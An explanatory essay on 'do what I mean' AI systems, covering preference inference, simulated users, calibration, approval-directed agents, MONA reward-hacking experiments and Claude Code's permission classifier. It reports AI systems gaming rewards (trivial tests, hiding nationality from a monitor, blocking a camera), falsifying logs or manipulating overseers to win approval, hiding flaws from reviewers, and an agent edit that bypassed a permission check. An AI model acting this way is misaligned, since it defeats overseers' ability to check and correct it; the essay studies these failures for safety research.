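Yudkowsky's main objection was to the phrase "obviously and badly wrong". Suppose a person can see into ten barrels but the machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The machine predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, which holds white balls. The person thinks this is an absurd mistake, but the guess was sensible given the machine's evidence. Yudkowsky therefore wanted predictions that are "really actually accurate", not just "reasonable given previously observed data".

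The barrels stand for parts of human judgement that earlier answers don't settle. Suppose the user has agreed nine times to delete recordings of old experiments. The tenth folder holds similar recordings, but the volunteer in them has died, and the user would want her family to have them. This can't be inferred from the nine earlier answers. A system trained on a great deal of human writing might still infer it, so the example is a stronger objection to a simple learner than to a current language model. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to cases that this wider evidence doesn't settle either.

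Christiano thought that the remaining errors would seldom be dangerous. He argued that even a poor model should predict that its user won't give a fatal order, and suggested that it would be about as easy to predict that the user doesn't want to lose control of their machines. Yudkowsky disagreed that a poor model would predict even the user's refusal to give a fatal order, at least in early systems. He worried that later systems, in searching for plans the user would approve, might find a fatal one that the user really would approve by mistake.

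They also disagreed about what a system could do without predicting its user well. Yudkowsky thought it might be much easier to build a cautious machine than one that predicts what people would think about the long-term effects of machines making burritos. The cautious machine would make a burrito, avoid needless side effects and report any large ones. Christiano doubted that anyone could tell a machine to avoid harm unless it could predict what the user would call a harm. On the server, a cautious machine could avoid much of the harm by changing as few files as possible and reporting what it removes. But a report listing 40,000 temporary files would be useless, and to shorten it sensibly the machine would have to predict which deletions the user would mind.

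### An objection raised once in a hundred rounds

Yudkowsky also described how a series of reasonable predictions could end in disaster. Suppose there is some important thing that a user would say in only 1 of every 100 rounds of questions, such as "has anyone checked that we can restore the backups?" In any single round, the best guess is that the user won't say it. If the rounds are independent, the probability that a real user says it at least once in 100 rounds is:

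1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A model that always gives the likeliest answer never says it, although each of its predictions was 99% likely to be right.

One fix is for the model to pick its answer at random according to the probabilities, instead of always giving the most likely one. It then raises the question in 1% of rounds and at least once in 63% of runs. This matches the real user only if the model has the right probability. If it assigns a probability of 0.1% per round, it raises the question in fewer than 10% of runs. The right probability would also be hard to learn, because a pseudo-genie that consults the real user in one round out of twenty would receive a one-in-a-hundred remark about once every 2,000 rounds.

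Sampling looks good here partly because the rounds are independent. In that case, the real user also goes 100 rounds without asking about the backups 37% of the time, so the original genie would often fail too. A user who is certain to ask eventually is harder to imitate. Suppose the user always asks exactly once in 100 rounds, with every round equally likely. A model that samples each round independently still misses the question in 37% of runs. A model that takes account of the whole conversation can avoid this, because after 99 rounds without the question it should give a 100% probability to the user asking in the last. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to give this answer, and replied in advance that there might be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated ones.

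A system can also use the probability that the user would object without simulating the user's answer. Christiano thought that a classifier trained to flag instructions with even a 1% chance of a vigorous objection would catch most of the ones people really would object to. The system could add up these chances and consult the real user when the total grew too large. At 1% per round, the chance that it has missed an objection passes 5% in the sixth round. With 5% as the limit, the user would have to answer one question every six rounds. The system would not have to guess when the user would have objected, but the 1% estimate would still have to be roughly right.

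### Why behaviour does not reveal wishes

Even a perfect prediction of the user's answers includes the user's mistakes. If a tired user would agree to delete the only copy of a dataset, an accurate model predicts this. To do better, a system has to separate what the user wants from the errors they make in pursuing it.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this easier problem wide open.

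More data can't help, because the table already contains all of it, and neither can better prediction, because a perfectly accurate model of a person will only imitate them. To improve on the person's choices, the system needs a theory of mistakes that determines which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano calls this theory "the main affair". Existing theories mostly assume that people choose well apart from random noise, but human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He suspects that a principled account of what the brain is optimising would give an answer like "reproductive success", which would not help a system work out what a user wants when they ask it to free disk space.

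Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about the same problem. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, and a planner *p* that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if:

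*p*(*R*) = π

Their first theorem states that for every behaviour π and every reward function *R*, some planner produces π when given *R*. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Because this planner makes π compatible with every reward function, behaviour alone cannot rule out any account of what the person wants.

For example, a user might archive a folder of results on Monday morning and delete a similar folder late on Friday. Most people would guess that the user wants to keep results and deleted the second folder by mistake, but other explanations fit both choices equally well.

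| Explanation | What the user values | How the user chooses | What a system serving those values does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Keeping results on both days | Well on Monday, badly on Friday | Archives on both days |
| Everything deliberate | Archiving on Monday, deleting on Friday | Always takes the most valued option | Archives on Monday, deletes on Friday |
| Everything perverse | Deleting on Monday, archiving on Friday | Always takes the least valued option | Deletes on Monday, archives on Friday |
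| No wishes | Nothing | From fixed habit | Has no reason to prefer either option |
| The slip reversed | Getting rid of results on both days | Badly on Monday, well on Friday | Deletes on both days |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour. The middle three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which are easy to construct for any behaviour. The last one comes from the first by reversing both the values and the way the user chooses. Without some assumption about how the user chooses, whatever the system does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss.

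When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, and found that this measure favours the wrong pairs. A degenerate pair needs little more than a record of the behaviour and a short instruction such as "take the most valued option". The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

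They argue that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to describe when people err and by how much. For example, in one anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture backed by examples, and the results about simplicity assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. But a designer relying on simplicity would have to show that it picks out the sensible pair, and nobody has done so.

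### Ways around the theorem

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour. A designer could try to find a small set of these assumptions and build it into the system. In the case of the two folders, it might be enough to assume that people make worse choices late at night and that their wishes about old results rarely change within a week.

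How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Calling fits either motive, but her reasoning can help distinguish them. If she called because of her cards, she is probably after the money. If she called because Bob's confidence convinced her that he would win, she probably wants to please him. Using this method on a real person would require knowing which brain processes represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is also hard to work out.

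In narrow settings, a specific theory of how people make mistakes can work well. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as planning a limited distance ahead, acting, and then planning again. This lets their system infer someone's goal even from a failed attempt. Christiano accepts such results for tasks like driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to extend to running a company.

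The system could also ask the user whether Friday's deletion was a mistake. Under the theorem, the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and it fits a user who always says the opposite of what they want. To rule out such a user, the system has to assume that people usually mean what they say. This is a mild assumption, and every procedure that includes a check already makes it. One commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that when someone's preferences remain unclear, the system could leave them as much freedom to choose as possible, even if this predictably satisfied their preferences less well. On the server, that would usually mean archiving the folder.

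The theorem is less of a problem for a veto than for an assistance game, because a veto doesn't require the user's reward function, only their reaction, which the system can test by asking them. The designer doesn't need a theory of the user's mistakes, but has to accept those mistakes along with the rest of the user's answers. Christiano's overseer should make fewer mistakes, because they think for a few hours before rating an action. Predicting what a person would say after that long is still predicting behaviour, and someone could occasionally check the prediction by giving a real person the time.

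### Simulated users and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models imitate users. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent does customer service work, such as looking up orders or changing flights, while a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 of the tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users dealing with the same agent. They combined six measures into a similarity score out of 100, covering how the customers wrote, how much they revealed at a time, how they asked for clarification, how they reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and how the customers rated the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

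The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They volunteered details that real people left out, and they complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Four models specially trained to imitate people did worse than the best general models. In a small trial, telling a model to behave more like the real customers lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

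Some of these differences hardly matter for DWIM, since a system can predict an objection without predicting how politely the user will phrase it. The difference in ratings matters more. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's conversations higher than people did, by 18% of the scale overall and 55% for how human the agent seemed. An approval-directed agent that relied on a model with this bias would overestimate its overseer's approval. The simulators also received the customer's goal in writing, an advantage that a DWIM system lacks.

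The accuracy of a simulated user also depends on who the real user is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. They grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The gap was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation understated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on easier ones. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39%. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate across the full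 set of retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

Both experiments measured how well a model imitates customers in general, while a DWIM system might have years of messages from one person. The participants were also role-playing, and newer models have replaced many of the ones tested. But outside the GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users, so a designer can't assume that better models will solve the problem. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. A team that built a user model for its server could do the same with real requests.

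### Requests that leave something out

A user model can't help if the system doesn't notice that it needs to ask something. Tests of whether a system notices missing information usually start from a complete request and remove part of it. *ClarEval* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to take a clear coding problem and leave out a constraint or make a term vague. The missing details become a list of answers that the agent can get by asking. According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), most earlier tests dealt with single functions or repairs to existing code, where a missing requirement usually has only local effects. In a project built from scratch, it can affect the whole design.

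*SWE-Clar* (2026) scores clarification and the finished program separately on each of its 100 tasks, because an agent might ask good questions and write bad software, or do the reverse. Its client is also played by a language model, so an agent may get answers from it more easily than from a real client.

In tests like these, the user usually knows what the request left out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the user doesn't. It first examines 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. The agent could have worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later from the project itself.

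They then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements. The user's first instruction never covered more than two of them and often covered none, but the agent could discover all five from the files, the records or its own experiments. In their running example, a checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

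Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 53 points lower. The rates fell this much even though the agents could ask the user questions at any time and submit their work up to four times, hearing about one resulting problem after each failed attempt. They often fixed the one case the user had complained about but missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have answered the question. Telling them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, instead of as a complete specification, recovered 16 to 34 points on a score that measures the share of requirements met.

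These results show a limit on user models that better prediction would not remove. The person who asked for the payment module would have approved the plan because they didn't know about the double charges, and a perfect model of that person would approve it too. The system has to find the double charges first, then ask the user about them or predict what the user would say. Similarly, no amount of knowledge about the user would reveal that the archive disk was too small for both the old results and the backup, because that is a fact about the server.

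### When the system misjudges its own accuracy

The ask-or-act rule allows for an imperfect user model, as long as the system knows how imperfect it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition. A system's confidence *c* is calibrated if, for every level *p*:

P(correct | *c* = *p*) = *p*

If a system is calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The evidence is mixed on whether language models are calibrated, and training on human ratings can make them overconfident.

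In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking an agent to look for bugs in the work, rather than just review it, produced the best-calibrated estimates.

On the server, the system should act without asking only if its chance of error is below 1.25%. An agent that expected to succeed 77% of the time would therefore still ask, however wrong that estimate was. Overconfidence does harm when the system is nearly certain, because it then acts without asking. The system that put its chance of error at 1% when it was really 10% lost an average of 40 minutes of the team's work per request, when a question would have taken 5.

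Calibration alone would not make the system efficient. If it misreads one request in ten and reports a 10% chance of error every time, it is perfectly calibrated but asks about all 100 requests, which takes 500 minutes. If it could pick out twenty doubtful requests that included all ten misreadings, it would need to ask only about those, which would take 100 minutes. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to be better at telling likely successes from likely failures before starting a task than when reviewing it afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. This would suit DWIMAC, which has to decide before acting whether to ask.

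Training can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent's confidence on whether its attempts succeeded, which its ordinary training already records. Even a weak agent's confidence then became a reliable early sign of failure in several test environments. To use this method for DWIM, a designer would need to record whether each result was what the user meant, and an automatic test of success may be a poor substitute. In the τ-bench experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures. On the server, a mistaken deletion may also go unnoticed until a colleague looks for the file months later.

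The team could instead test the system's near-certain guesses by having it check them with the user for a while. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1.25% of these guesses are wrong, the team would need to see about 240 correct guesses in a row, which would take 20 hours of the users' time at 5 minutes each. The same test for the 99.999999% reliability that Yudkowsky mentions would require about 300 million correct guesses in a row.

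## Whether a veto catches the plans that matter

If a system predicts its user perfectly, a veto will stop every plan the user would refuse, whether the user gives the veto or the system predicts it. But it won't stop a harmful plan that the user would accept, so it can be no better than the user's judgement when they decide.

### Flaws the user cannot see

The critics give the example of code with security holes that no reviewer can find. A perfect model of the reviewers would approve that code, just as the reviewers do.

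How much harm this does depends on whether anything makes hidden flaws more common. Suppose 10% of programs have a security hole and reviewers find nine holes out of ten. If the holes are accidental, about 1.1% of the programs that pass review still have one. But if the system is also rewarded for speed, and secure programs take longer to write, training favours programs that skip whatever precautions the reviewers can't check. Nearly every program could end up with a hole while the reviewers find fewer and fewer, so the programs would seem to be getting safer.

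The same thing could happen on the server. Suppose the team accepts any clean-up if the system reports that the archive copies are good. A system rewarded for speed could learn to compare only the first megabyte of each file with its copy, and nobody would notice until they needed a file. Christiano's imaginary overseer, who has hours to think and assistants to help, would catch more of these shortcuts, but would still approve any plan whose flaws the system can hide from the whole group.

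### Plans that change the judge

A plan can also win the user's approval by changing what the user believes. Suppose the system deletes the only copy of a dataset, then edits the log to falsely show that the folder was empty. The user reads the log and is pleased. A system that aims for the user's approval afterward has a reason to choose this plan.

AI researcher Abram Demski examined this problem in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He starts with a machine that gets its reward from software. If the machine tries to increase the reward it predicts it will get, it has a reason to tamper with that software. Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading" because changing the machine's design removes that reason. The machine can use the current software to judge each plan, instead of predicting the reward it will get later. A plan to rewrite the software then scores badly because it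 achieves nothing that the current version rewards.

In the hard version of the problem, the judge is a person, and tampering means deceiving or manipulating them. Approval-directed agents apply the same change of design. In symbols, with the notation reconstructed, a system can choose the plan *x* that maximises either of these:

- future verdict: A(*x*, the person after *x*)
- present verdict: A(*x*, the person now)

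A is the approval that this version of the person gives the plan. The user might give the plan with the false log an approval of 0.95 afterwards, but only 0.02 now if they knew what it involved. Honest archiving might get 0.85 both times. A system would therefore falsify the log if it maximised future approval, but archive the files honestly if it maximised present approval.

Christiano gave a more exact example when readers asked whether his agent, Arthur, would manipulate its overseer, Hugh. Suppose action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. A system that compares the ratings it would receive after each action chooses X, because X's rating would be 0.1 higher. Arthur compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give both actions, so it chooses Y whether or not it expects Hugh's ratings to have gone up.

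Christiano admitted that this protection has a gap, because a manipulated Hugh might rank manipulation highest. If Arthur expects to manipulate Hugh, it also expects Hugh to approve of the manipulation, so the expectation could be self-fulfilling. To fix this, Christiano proposed defining approval as the rating Hugh would give an action if Arthur did not take it.

Checking with the real user brings back some of the danger, because showing them a plan summary is also an action that can influence them. If the system picks the wording most likely to get a "yes", it is again maximising a future verdict. The designer would have to apply the present-verdict rule to the summary too, and ask whether the user, before reading it, would want the system to describe the plan that way.

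### A judge inside the machine

In 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes took up Demski's distinction and raised problems with putting it into practice. One is that no real person could do the judging. People consider several plans a second, so a system doing many years' worth of work might need billions or trillions of judgements. It would also represent its plans in terms that nobody could read. The system therefore needs a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute's judgements may drift from the person's. Its errors do more damage than they would in an occasional check, because it steers the system's thinking at every step.

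The other problem is that the substitute has only the person's knowledge. Byrnes imagines a system that is inventing new nanotechnology and has to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The supervisor has no idea what this means, so a faithful copy of the supervisor can't evaluate it either. If the copy rejects every unfamiliar idea, the system can't invent much, but if the copy accepts unfamiliar ideas by default, it isn't evaluating them.

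Byrnes does not believe in Christiano's proposed methods for building approval-directed agents, but he thinks human pride shows that the basic idea can work. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he doesn't try to get it by fooling Hugh, even if he is sure he could. Although the trick would later please the real Hugh, Alex drops the idea because, while considering it, he imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes suspects that the human brain has an innate reward for this kind of imagined approval.

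The analogy partly answers the problem of the judge's ignorance. As Byrnes points out, the admired person may be dead or fictional and know nothing about string theory, yet influence how a string theorist behaves. Someone who prizes honesty would object to a faked result in any field. In the server example, such a judge would reject the false log without knowing anything about file systems. But the judge would not notice that the system had checked only the first megabyte of each copy unless the system volunteered that information.

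A commenter objected that if the imagined judge's approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was studying pride to learn how motivation works and had no plan to build a machine based on it. People also sometimes deceive those they admire, so pride is weaker evidence that the arrangement is reliable than that it is possible.

### Searching for plans that look good

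Even a judge whom nobody manipulates can pick a terrible plan from a large enough set, as Stuart Armstrong argued in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to people, who choose which one to make real. It would design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering in details too complicated for anyone to inspect.

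Armstrong then removes the evil designer. If a siren world is possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find it. The search picks the world that does best under inspection, so it wouldn't help if good worlds outnumbered siren worlds, as one might expect since a siren world needs both the suffering and the means to conceal it. Armstrong expects the search to pick a "marketing world", in which everything serves to impress the inspector. He compares a world of independent, happy people with a world of puppets that can be made to show any feeling. The puppets can display more of whatever sign of happiness an inspector looks for. Adding automatic tests before the inspection doesn't help, because the search then finds worlds that pass the tests as well.

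Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could choose at random among the worlds they would call acceptable or, as a reader suggested, take the first acceptable one they find. They could also restrict the search to worlds that follow from a few realistic decisions. For example, 25 yes-or-no choices lead to about 33 million worlds, probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. This restriction works only if none of the choices involves switching on an AI system that aims to pass the inspection.

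A small calculation shows the effect of searching harder. Suppose one plan in a million hides a disaster and looks better than every honest plan. If a system examines *n* random plans and takes the most attractive, it picks a disaster with probability:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance of a disaster is 0.1% if the system examines a thousand plans, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. If the system instead takes the first acceptable plan, and one plan in ten is acceptable, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, however many plans it could have examined.

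One reader doubted that anyone could search whole universes, and asked how he could be seduced by one he couldn't observe. Armstrong answered that the same danger arises when an AI system simulates the consequences of its own choice and people glance at the result before approving it, which is very close to the check in DWIMAC. The reader also asked why anyone would let an untrustworthy system explore possible futures when they could ask a trustworthy one what is good. Armstrong took this as another argument against relying on a system that is constrained but doesn't share people's values.

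A veto with a threshold resembles Armstrong's remedy, because a plan only has to be acceptable. An approval-directed agent that searches widely for the highest rating is more exposed. But a system that searches hard for the fastest plan that passes the veto may find one that is fast because it skips something the user would never notice. To keep the benefit of the threshold, the system has to stop at an early acceptable plan or consider only the kinds of plan that people normally use.

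### Training on approval of each step

A designer can also limit which plans a system learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. A "reward hack" is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designer would not want. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check and then exploiting its absence.

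Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action so as to maximise:

reward now + expected reward from all later steps

An early step that spoils a later check therefore pays off. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing how the step turned out. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues say Christiano's approval-directed agents have a similar aim, which MONA puts into a form that researchers can train and test.

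They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks.

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, and ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.
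- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it reported a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English woman with the same finances, it warned of an "extremely low margin". The monitor penalised almost none of this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.
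- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the round. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole for extra reward. With MONA, it pushed in one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast and began testing versions in which a machine learns the overseer's approval.

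These results are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive that ordinary training creates, since both methods used the same feedback in each comparison. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues designed them to encourage hacking.

MONA also makes a system less capable, because the system can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, both because of this limitation and because people can still catch and correct most reward hacks.

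MONA also doesn't stop a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, or a program with a security hole that its reviewers can't see. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. They also show that a system trained this way still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step under review.

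The approval must come before anyone sees the outcome. In a variation on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each case, and the result was used as the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries because this helped the copy score well. A team that trained its server system on how satisfied users were with finished clean-ups would create the same kind of incentive.

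### When the user stops reading

A person can judge a plan only if they read it. In "Valley of Dangerous Complacency" on Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that users will stop checking a system that is nearly always right. At 99% reliability, 10,000 requests produce about 100 errors, but the user sees 99 good plans for every bad one and comes to see reading them as a waste of time.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. By default, it has asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests, since most commands are safe.

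An experiment in the later post is stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the text of a permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The real rate may well be higher, since the testers had less to lose than users working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an alternative to manual approval. But the fall during a session fits the warning about complacency.

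People seem to review whole plans more carefully than individual requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may simply need changing more often, but the difference gives some support to DWIMAC, which would ask about a few summarised plans instead of every command.

Users can turn the checks off, and according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. A system can also reduce its checks by learning from the user's habits. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that treated a simulated user's 95% approval rate as a preference for fewer check-ins and stopped asking about low-risk plans. It kept asking when it found signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files. Without that exception, a user who approved everything out of boredom would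 train the system to stop asking.

### Automatic vetoes

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission requests with a predicted veto. A separate language model decides whether each command goes beyond what the user authorised. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't use that reasoning to persuade it to approve a command. In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked to 943.

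The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic's earlier post reported a test on 52 commands from employees' sessions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The classifier allowed 17% of these commands, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

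Vague requests are harder still. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 clean-up and maintenance requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact targets or the risk often were not. In one, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held other people's jobs. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20%). It was stricter where mistakes would affect shared or live systems, but it also blocked 35% of safe actions there, compared with 9% elsewhere. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the classifier, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely without it.

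The table below applies these rates to 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The rows show how much the result depends on the kind of request. They are not a ranking, because the tests used different tasks and versions of auto mode.

| Who or what checks | Harmful actions allowed, out of 100 | Safe actions blocked, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 86 | No figure |
| Paid testers after 50 requests | About 95 | No figure |
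| Auto mode, on the testers' commands | 11 | No figure |
| Auto mode, on Anthropic employees' work | 17 | 40 |
| Auto mode, on the requests from Ji and colleagues | 81 | About 1,960 |

The request to make room on the server is most like the requests in the last row. A predicted veto seems to work well when a command looks dangerous whatever the user wanted, and badly when the danger depends on whose files the user meant.

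### What sets off a check

Even an attentive user can't stop a plan that a DWIMAC system never asks about because it has underestimated the consequences, for instance by mistaking the only copy of a dataset for a duplicate. Anthropic designed its classifier to block mistakes such as an agent believing that a system other people are using is a test system. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may still allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or there is too little context about the environment.

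These failures compound. Suppose a system asks the user about half of its harmful plans, the user reads 60% of the summaries, and a careful reader would spot the harm in 80% of those summaries. The veto then stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of the harmful plans. Even if the user read every summary carefully, the veto would stop only 40%.

A designer can reduce the dependence on estimates by tying checks to the type of action. A rule that requires approval for every deletion applies even when the system is sure that a file is worthless. But such rules can leave some types of action unchecked. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because users can normally review and reverse such edits. Ji and colleagues found that 93 of the 253 actions in their test took this route, and 51 of those were unsafe. When the agent couldn't find the usual command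 for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. The agent wasn't trying to evade the check, but the edit bypassed it because the rule depended on which tool the agent used rather than on whether changing the jobs would cause harm.

If an action is reversible, a check can also come after it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval methods for coding agents in a test setting that rolls back any blocked command and tells the agent why. A similar system could free space on a copy of the server and let the user or a classifier examine the actual file changes, rather than a prediction of them, before making them permanent. This method can't recall an email or restore data on someone else's machine. The loan experiment also suggests using these verdicts only to block actions, because a system trained on them would learn to produce changes that look right to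 whoever inspects them.

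## Which of a user's meanings counts

Even if a system could predict every answer its user might give, its designer would still have to decide which answers it should act on. A person might give one answer when excited, another the next morning and a third after a year's thought, and none of these has to match what is good for them. Value ambiguity means that there is no single fact about what a person wants, because their wishes, considered judgements and interests differ.

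### An order given in excitement

One of Herd's critics, who wants a mathematically precise definition of DWIM, imagines the operator of a new AGI who has just switched it on. In the excitement of the moment, the operator tells it to distribute a cure for ageing, and pictures helicopters spraying the cure from the air. The system could do any of the following:

- make the cure and spray it from helicopters, as the operator pictures;
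- use aeroplanes instead, because they are more efficient;
- point out a problem the operator would probably think of later, such as a rash reaction from other governments, and offer a chance to cancel;
- explain problems the operator would never have thought of, and teach any new ideas needed to understand them;
- teach the operator better ways to examine their own values before they judge the plan;
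- remind the operator that they had meant to be careful, and ask whether they want to start with something this big;
- decide that the order was really a clumsy request for human flourishing, and pursue that in whatever way works best.

The critic claims that no objective cut-off separates these readings, only the human sense of what is normal.

The readings divide fairly clearly, however, into four in which the system talks to the operator and waits, and three in which it acts at once. A designer could let the system interpret freely when deciding what to tell the operator, but allow it to change only the means when it acts. It could then use aeroplanes instead of helicopters, but could not start an unrequested programme for human flourishing. But the line between means and ends depends on what the operator cares about. If they chose helicopters because people would hear them coming and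 could go indoors, high-flying aeroplanes would remove that warning. Talking can also affect what happens, since an operator who has learned new ways to examine their values may give different orders.

The critic seems right that no cut-off exists independently of human judgement, but a system might still learn one. People have no formula for when a joke goes too far, but they agree about many cases, and a system trained on their writing can learn much of what they agree on. It is harder to know whether the learned boundary would hold for an order nobody has given before. A system that can wait doesn't need to find the boundary exactly, because it can stop early and ask. Asking the operator would delay the cure by a few hours, while an unwanted release might be impossible to reverse.

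Readings that depend on long reflection face further objections, which one participant collected in the discussion of *Alignment*, Trott's proposal to do what a person would have wanted after careful thought. The arguments a person comes to trust may depend on their mood when they hear them. Richard Ngo had pointed out that there is no standard way to make a person more intelligent, so a designer has to choose which changes to make, and different choices may produce different wishes.

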